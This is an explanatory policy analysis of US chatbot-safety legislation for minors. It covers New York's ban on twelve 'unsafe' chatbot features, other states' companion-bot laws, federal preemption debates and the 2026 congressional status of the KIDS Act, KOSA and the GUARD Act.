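New York already had a companion law, which requires crisis protocols and reminders that the chatbot is not human. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* puts its maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. In June 2026, the legislature passed a second, much tougher law by 137 votes to 0 in the Assembly and 60 to 0 in the Senate. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

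The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) forbids 12 "unsafe" features rather than companion chatbots as such. It applies to any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT and Gemini. It exempts customer-service bots, narrow research or technical tools that cannot respond on other topics, and systems that businesses use internally. The bill's text does not support Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026), which described the law as a ban on companion chatbots for minors that leaves general-purpose assistants alone.

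A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human, is alive, has human emotions or has a personal relationship with the user. It may not flatter the user, offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals. It may not promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse, or produce sexually explicit material. It may not encourage a child to keep secrets, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help from a suitable adult. That last rule covers conduct that the Raines allege and that the GUARD Act would not make an offence in itself.

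An app like Character.AI could hardly keep its characters under these rules, so the law probably amounts to a ban on role-play companions. It also covers some harmless products, such as an imitation Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson, because the chatbot presents itself as a human character and the law has no exemption for education. The Business Council of New York State objected that the bill would effectively keep minors from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. That overstates the effect, since a plain homework assistant could comply, but the council was right that the definition is broad. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

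Two of the rules could make chatbots less safe for a teenager in danger. One bars a chatbot from asking unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote. The other bars it from using information about a minor's mental health that is more than 12 hours old or comes from an earlier session. Like the session limit in Markey's privacy bill, this second rule could make a chatbot ignore a hint of suicide that Nora, the invented 15-year-old, dropped the night before. New York's attorney general can issue regulations and could at least clarify that a question such as "Are you safe?" counts as a direct response to a worrying remark.

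The law protects only minors, but companies will have to check adults' ages too. They may offer the features forbidden to minors only to users they have found to be adults by an approved method, so everyone else must get the restricted version. At least one method must either work without a government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. The company must delete the age-check data once it has tried to determine the user's age, unless another law requires keeping it.

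Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, a tenth of the GUARD Act's maximum. She can also seek damages, the company's profits from the violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data. The law does not give families a new right to sue.

### What the other states require

The count of 12 comes from *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were in force by 1 September. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. The table does not include Adam's Law or New York's second law, which came later.

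| Requirement | States |
|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI system | All 12 |
| Maintain a protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm | All 12 |
| Take extra measures to protect minors | 10 (not New York or Rhode Island) |
| Respond further to repeated or severe signs of crisis | Colorado, Georgia, Oregon |
| Estimate users' ages | Colorado and, where there is a risk of sexual content, Georgia |
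| Keep minors from companions that could foreseeably cause listed harms | Connecticut |

At least eight further state laws deal only with chatbots that offer mental health care or claim to.

Most of the state laws require a crisis referral and little more. Oregon's also requires a further response, based on clinical best practice, if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis information. This requirement addresses a failure in the SAFE-Teen tests, where chatbots sometimes dropped a safety step after the teenager refused help.

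Most state chatbot laws require companies to take reasonable measures against harmful replies. Connecticut's law instead forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot at all if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since almost any large language model will sometimes produce harmful replies, a strict reading of the law could keep most companion chatbots away from minors.

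States differ even on how often chatbots must give reminders. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) found that five states require one every three hours for all users, four require the same for minors only, and Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors.

More state laws are likely. Legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills since 2025 on chatbot safeguards and on AI in fields such as healthcare, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). Arizona's governor, however, vetoed a companion chatbot bill in June.

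### Google and the state bills

Technology companies have helped shape these laws. McQue reported for NPR in September that Google was helping write state chatbot rules while pushing for loopholes.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* described similar bills in six states. All but Georgia's exempted web applications, which could cover popular chatbots from companies such as Google and Meta. A law with that exemption might regulate a small companion app but not a chatbot that far more children use. The bills also restricted private lawsuits, and the tightest restrictions left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that this could be a problem in states where the attorney general lacks the staff to bring cases.

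The fiercest dispute was in Colorado. Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies, alleged in *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* that Google's lobbyists had written the state's bill to give the industry cover. Cynthia Montoya, Juliana Peralta's mother, fought the bill. Her state senator, Kyle Mullica, invoked Juliana's death when he proposed a stricter rule on sexual content. The Miami Herald reported that his amendment passed. It requires chatbots to end conversations that turn sexually explicit, while the original bill only required companies to try to prevent such content.

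The bill's House sponsor, Sean Camacho, openly said that he and his colleagues had worked with technology companies. In KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026), he said they wanted rules companies could reasonably implement in Colorado without changing how they operated elsewhere. His account confirms that lawmakers consulted companies, as they ordinarily do, but not that Google wrote the bill.

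Colorado's finished law is one of only two among the 12 that required companies to estimate users' ages, and it covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation, so it does not clearly favor the industry. In August the state's attorney general also proposed rules under which the office would consider how well a company had tested and monitored its safeguards and fixed the problems it found. The critics have a stronger case on enforcement, because a strict rule may have little effect if a state gives families no right to sue and its attorney general has few lawyers.

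### Floor, ceiling or silence

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also specify how much states may still regulate. Lawyers call the override of state law preemption.

Congress could require every chatbot to tell minors that it is an AI system and to give them a hotline number if they mention suicide. If that law set a floor, states could add requirements but not weaken the federal ones. New York's ban on unsafe features would stay in force, so a company would have to give a 15-year-old in Buffalo the federal notices and keep its chatbot from flattering her. In a state without a chatbot law, only the federal duties would apply.

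A federal ceiling would forbid states from adding their own requirements. New York could no longer enforce its ban on flattery, simulated relationships or encouraging secrecy, even though Congress had not replaced it. Companies would follow one set of rules nationwide, but teenagers in New York would have less protection than before.

If the federal law did not mention state laws, judges would have to decide whether Congress intended to override them. They would ask whether a company could obey both laws, and whether New York's law interfered with the purpose of the federal one. Most of New York's law would probably survive, because a chatbot can give out a hotline number without flattering users. Companies could still argue that Congress had deliberately chosen light rules and that New York's law undermined that choice, and the litigation could take years.

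The wording of a ceiling also matters to families who sue. In 1978 Congress barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services, and the Supreme Court later used that phrase to block some passengers' claims under state consumer law. A clause barring state laws "relating to" chatbots could threaten suits like the Raines', unless Congress expressly protected them.

### Where the KIDS Act draws the line

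The KIDS Act at first came closer to capping how strict state laws could be. When House Republicans advanced it in March without any Democratic votes, Democrats said it would limit states' ability to pass stronger laws, according to Axios. Demand Progress (2026), a progressive campaign group, called it a bill to protect AI companies when they harm children.

The two parties on the Energy and Commerce Committee then negotiated a new text. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) cited a source close to the talks who said preemption would now create a floor. In Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said the clause had the "explicit intent" of letting states pass and enforce stronger laws, including laws with a duty of care. The law firm Pillsbury also reads the revised text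 as overriding state laws that conflict with the federal rules but preserving those that give greater protection, and it warns companies not to expect a single national standard.

On that reading, Adam's Law and New York's ban would largely survive the KIDS Act. Rules that protect children in one way but put them at risk in another would be harder to judge. New York's 12-hour limit on using mental health information protects a child's privacy but may cause a chatbot to miss a warning sign. If a federal rule ever required chatbots to consider earlier warnings, a judge would have to decide which law was more protective.

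Senator Richard Blumenthal opposes even a preemption clause that only sets a floor, telling Axios that preemption "should not be a part of it, period". He and Senator Maria Cantwell have argued that the House bill could affect state privacy laws and current lawsuits, according to IAPP's *US House passes the KIDS Act*. Their fear of losing stronger state laws looks exaggerated if the clause works as Pallone says. But a company's lawyers could argue over any such clause, and a state with a small legal budget might settle to avoid a dispute.

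### The White House and the Senate draft

President Donald Trump wants to limit state AI laws but has promised to spare those that protect children. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking officials to draft a federal law overriding them. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law. Under the order, the draft should not override lawful state rules on child safety, but there is no such exception for the lawsuits.

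The administration repeated the exception in 2026, when it asked Congress not to preempt state rules protecting children from harmful chatbot interactions, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). A White House framework from March also endorsed parental controls and protections against sexual and self-harm content for minors. But when New York's law was signed in late October, Levy described Trump as dismissing concerns about AI and warning states not to regulate it.

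A child-safety exception to federal override might not preserve an entire state law. SB 243's suicide protocol protects adults as well as minors, as do the crisis rules in other states. If Congress exempted only rules for minors, companies could challenge the rest, and adults like those in the OpenAI suits could lose these protections.

Child safety has also become part of the bargaining over a broader federal override of state AI laws. The KIDS Act does not include general preemption of those laws. POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval* called such preemption a major Silicon Valley priority and said Senate Republicans were expected to take it up. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that House leaders expected White House support for the package, possibly in return for their backing a general preemption law later. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn has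 worked with the White House on a deal that would combine child safety and preemption. Toscano and Hayden warned of this kind of trade in 2025.

In September, Reuters reported on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating it with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of unsafe models. The senators had not published the text, so the scope of the override was unclear.

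If a federal override covered only state laws on catastrophic risk, such as the use of AI to build biological weapons, it would not affect the chatbot laws. If it covered every state law on the most advanced models, it could remove state protections for users of ChatGPT and Gemini while leaving them in place for users of small companion apps that run on weaker models. Families would then lose state rules on self-harm in exchange for a federal duty that does not deal with self-harm.

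### One national rule or stronger state laws

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company should not have to build a different chatbot for every state. The burden is heaviest for small developers, who cannot pay lawyers to compare a dozen definitions of "companion". Supporters also argue that a child's protection should not depend on where the child lives, and 38 states had no companion law of this kind on 1 September. Some state legislators agree. Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, told reporters that national rules would be better for consistency, "but we can't wait".

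The burden of complying with differing state laws is easy to overstate. All 12 laws require a disclosure and a crisis protocol, and a company could satisfy every state's reminder rule by reminding all users once an hour. Tech Times expects companies to apply the strictest state's rules nationwide instead of building separate products. That would extend New York's protections to children in Texas, although Texans would have had no say in writing them.

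States can also correct their mistakes faster. California found its chatbot law's rules for minors too weak and replaced them within a year. COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, dates from 1998, and Congress is still debating how to extend it to teenagers. With so little evidence about which safeguards work, it would be risky to impose one set of rules nationwide and forbid states to try others. If Oregon's clinical standard turns out to help suicidal teenagers more than New York's list of forbidden features, other states could copy it.

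That is a good argument for a federal floor, but it does not address state rules that conflict. If one state requires a company to keep a record of a teenager's suicidal remark and another requires the company to delete it, the company cannot follow both rules when she travels between them. Following the strictest privacy rule would mean deleting the record everywhere. Congress could resolve only such conflicts, for example by allowing short safety notes in every state, and leave other state laws in force.

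## Where the bills stand in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not sent the president any of the bills on chatbots and minors. The House had passed the KIDS Act, and two Senate committees had approved their own bills with no votes against. There was no sign that the full Senate had voted on any of these bills or that leaders had merged them.

| Bill | Latest major step |
|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April |
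| KIDS Act | House passed it 267–117 on 29 June |
| KOSA | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August; one senator blocked quick passage on 30 September |
| CHATBOT Act | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |
| SCREEN Act, on age checks for pornography sites | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August |

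Several newer bills started late in the term. Senator Curtis unveiled the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The Kim-Husted companion bill and the People-First Chatbot Act followed in July. These bills and the older AI LEAD Act do not appear to have had a floor vote in either chamber.

### The GUARD Act's wait for the Senate floor

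The GUARD Act was the first of the main bills to clear a Senate committee. K-12 Dive reported that House members from both parties introduced a companion bill on the day of the vote. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican and one of the Senate sponsors, asked the leaders of both parties to move quickly, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

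Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, reported the bill to the full Senate on 11 May, and U.S. Senate records list it as Calendar No. 406. The calendar lists bills that the Senate may take up, but a low number does not guarantee an early vote. The majority leader, John Thune, decides which bills come to the floor. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley demanded an immediate vote and threatened to force the issue if Thune did not schedule one.

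Hawley and Blumenthal also pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, but on a different bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that their letter concerned S. 2938, which would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. They sent it after AI agents had hacked into public websites. The two senators sponsor both bills, so a headline about "their AI bill" could easily mislead a parent following the GUARD Act. The letter also shows how quickly other AI risks came to compete with child safety for the Senate's time.

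### How the KIDS Act passed the House

The KIDS Act, by contrast, started as a package of 12 bills that Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee combined in March and approved without Democratic support. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, later reached a compromise with Frank Pallone that softened the package's override of state laws and added privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers, which are companies that trade in personal information. Roll Call reported that the negotiators released further changes on Friday 26 June. The House voted the following Monday.

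House leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure normally meant for bills with wide support. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments, so nobody could force a vote on adding KOSA's duty of care. It also requires two-thirds of the members voting to support the bill for it to pass.

On 29 June, the bill received 267 of the 384 votes cast, where a two-thirds majority required 256. It would have failed if 12 supporters had voted no, or if 17 of the about 50 members who did not vote had opposed it. Under the ordinary procedure, it would have needed only a simple majority of 193.

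A week earlier, Senator Blumenthal had called the revised package "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

### The Senate's package and the failed shortcut

Before the House vote, Senator Maria Cantwell worried that the Senate Commerce Committee might take up the KIDS Act. On 5 August, the committee instead unanimously approved four Senate bills. Two of them, the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, deal directly with chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

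The two chambers planned to begin negotiating in the autumn, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). On 30 September, before they had reached any agreement, Blumenthal tried to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt* (Ibrahim, 2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, supports Paul and quotes him warning of a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" and of damage to protected speech.

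KOSA could still pass after Paul's objection, but only if Thune gave it floor time, and the Senate was about to leave until after the elections. Blumenthal's request covered only KOSA, which may not apply to ChatGPT at all, so granting it would not have advanced the two chatbot bills.

On the same day, Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead sponsor, that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) described this as part of the two Republicans' long dispute over how to regulate AI. Cruz chairs the committee that had approved KOSA eight weeks earlier, so the people who would have to assemble a Senate package disagree with one another.

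Negotiations with the House had made little visible progress by October. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, told reporters she knew of no talks on the subject during the recess, though committee staff from the two chambers had met about several issues and child safety was "probably one of them". Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) also reported that she wanted any final package to set a minimum age for social media. Neither the KIDS Act nor KOSA sets one, and adding it would give negotiators another contested issue to settle.

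### The defence bill as a way through

The remaining weeks of the term are called the lame-duck session because members who are retiring or have lost their seats can still vote. The most promising bill to attach chatbot legislation to in that session is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

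One online-safety measure is in the Senate version, as part of a manager's amendment, which is a bundle of changes that the senators in charge of a bill offer together. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that the amendment included a bill by Hawley and Dick Durbin. That bill would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp did not name any of the chatbot bills as part of the amendment.

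Leaders could still add one of these measures to the final defence bill, which sometimes includes provisions that neither chamber's version contained. They are most likely to accept text that both chambers' committees already support. The KIDS Act's hotline and disclosure rules might qualify, since they resemble duties that many senators favour, but KOSA's duty of care does not. The GUARD Act is in between. No senator on the Judiciary Committee voted against it, but the House committee that negotiated the KIDS Act chose not to include a ban on companions.

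Hawley and Durbin introduced another bill on 16 November. It would stop companies from using agreements customers accept in advance to force cases about minors harmed online into private arbitration. The hearing the next day concerned the gaming platform Roblox, but the bill could also help parents like the Texas mother whose case Character.AI tried to move out of court. With less than seven weeks left in the term, its sponsors had little chance of passing it as a separate bill.

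### Why agreement has not produced a law

Members of Congress disagree about what companies should have to do about the risk of chatbots encouraging a child's suicide, though hardly any argue that chatbots should be free to do so. The Senate's KOSA sponsors insist on a duty of care, while the House deliberately left it out, and Roll Call found that members in each chamber treated the question as non-negotiable. The dispute is mainly about social media, but the House put its chatbot rules in the same package, so they cannot become law until the chambers either settle the dispute or separate the two subjects.

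The Senate's chatbot bills also conflict with each other. The Judiciary Committee's GUARD Act would ban companions for minors, while the Commerce Committee's CHATBOT Act would let a parent approve a teenager's account. If Congress passed both as written, the GUARD Act would require Character.AI to refuse a teenager whose parent had approved her account under the CHATBOT Act. Someone would have to write a rule for such cases. Each committee has an interest in its own bill prevailing, and neither can order the other to give way.

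Time is the next obstacle. Once a senator has objected to quick passage, the Senate has to go through waiting periods and, after it votes to limit debate, up to 30 more hours of debate. One contested bill can take up most of a week. In December the Senate also has to deal with the defence bill, government funding and the president's nominees, so Thune would have to decide the bill was worth the time even if he expected it to pass easily.

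A lack of votes is not KOSA's main problem in the Senate, which passed a similar version 91–3 in July 2024. The House never voted on that version, partly because its Republican leaders feared it could lead to censorship, and the bill lapsed in January 2025. A bill on sexual deepfakes may now lapse in the same way. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but Mollenkamp reported that the House had still not taken it up by mid-November.

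House leaders have been reluctant to act on AI more generally. In September, Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on it before a six-week recess and said Congress should "not smother American innovation", according to Solender. That week, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. Trump and Johnson were reacting to warnings about catastrophic risks. The White House has been more willing to support protections for children, but a chatbot bill can lose that support if leaders attach it to broader AI rules.

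Civil-liberties groups oppose both chambers' approaches. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, McKinney (2026), in *The House Passed The KIDS Act*, called the House bill a "disjointed package" and urged the Senate to reject it. The foundation also opposes KOSA. Carolyn Iodice of FIRE said the KIDS Act would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet", Roll Call reported. A House-Senate compromise would probably not satisfy these groups, because they object to features the bills share, including pressure on companies to find out users' ages.

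### Whether a weak law would be worse than none

Child-safety advocates also disagree about what Congress should do. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and its allies want the Senate to reject the KIDS Act and pass KOSA. Guthrie and Pallone accept that their bill leaves work undone. Guthrie called it "an important milestone — not a finish line", and Pallone said he knew some parents wanted Congress to go further.

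The opponents have good reason to doubt that Congress would return to the subject soon, given how long it has debated updating COPPA. But the KIDS Act leaves injury suits and stronger state laws in place, which makes a weak first step less dangerous.

Rejecting the House bill would mean rejecting the only chatbot rules for minors that either chamber has passed this term, and KOSA would not clearly replace them. An advocate who cares mostly about social media could reasonably prefer to wait for a duty of care. One who wants every chatbot to give a suicidal teenager a hotline number next year has more reason to accept the House bill, or to ask the Senate to pass the bill's chatbot provisions separately.

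### Industry opposition and lobbying

The technology industry has publicly opposed the Senate bills. Before the Judiciary Committee's vote, Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, called the GUARD Act an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism". She warned that age checks would create stores of sensitive documents for criminals to steal, Roll Call reported. In August she objected to KOSA, saying it would give federal officials more say over what children may read.

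Hawley told Fox News that the GUARD Act had survived a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The committee's unanimous vote suggests that companies failed to turn any member against the bill. They may have influenced its contents, because the committee narrowed the age checks and the definition of a companion before approving it. But EFF and other critics had asked for similar changes, so the amendments alone do not show whose arguments persuaded the senators.

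Official filings show only part of this effort. Companies and trade groups that lobby Congress must report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they discussed. For 2024, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI about $1.8 million. Those totals cover all of each company's federal lobbying and are not broken down by bill, so nobody can use them to calculate what the industry spent against the GUARD Act or KOSA. The reports also generally leave out advertising that urges the public to contact Congress.

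Lobbying reports for October to December are due on 20 January 2027, after the current Congress ends. The public will therefore not know who lobbied on the bills during the lame-duck session until the bills have passed or lapsed.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They will hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats, according to *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Votes taken in 2026 will have no formal effect once the new Congress begins in January, but a reintroduced bill that previously won unanimous votes should move through committee more easily.

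The change of control will matter most for who sets the agenda. Democrats will replace Thune as Senate majority leader and Johnson as Speaker. Cantwell, who wants a duty of care and opposed the House package, is next in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, where Cruz has favoured parental controls. Pallone is next in line to lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He negotiated the KIDS Act with a Republican chairman, and with a majority he may ask for more than he got in June. Cantwell and Pallone would probably agree on a duty of care more easily than Cruz and Guthrie would, but Republicans could be harder to win over.

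Democrats will still need six Republican votes to end debate on a bill, even if all 54 of their senators support it. The GUARD Act should be able to get those votes. It had five Republican sponsors by December 2025, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, and every Republican on the Judiciary Committee later voted for it. Some of those supporters are leaving the Senate. Durbin is retiring too, so the AI LEAD Act and the arbitration bill will each lose one of their two main sponsors.

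Trump will still be able to veto bills, and Democrats would need about 35 House Republicans and 13 Republican senators to override him if every member voted. He might not veto a narrow child-safety bill, since the White House has endorsed some protections for minors, but he could veto a bill that combined those protections with strict rules for AI developers.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has privately proposed a bipartisan House select committee on AI, Solender reported. The committee could help members reconcile competing proposals, but unless House leaders gave it the power to write bills, the Energy and Commerce Committee would still have to approve the text.

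The election also gives Democrats who want a duty of care less reason to accept the KIDS Act in December, since they will control both chambers within weeks. Republicans who prefer parental controls, or want limits on state AI laws, have more reason to offer concessions now. Waiting is still risky for the advocates, because KOSA won 91 Senate votes in 2024 but was not law two years later, and the new majority will have many other promises to keep.
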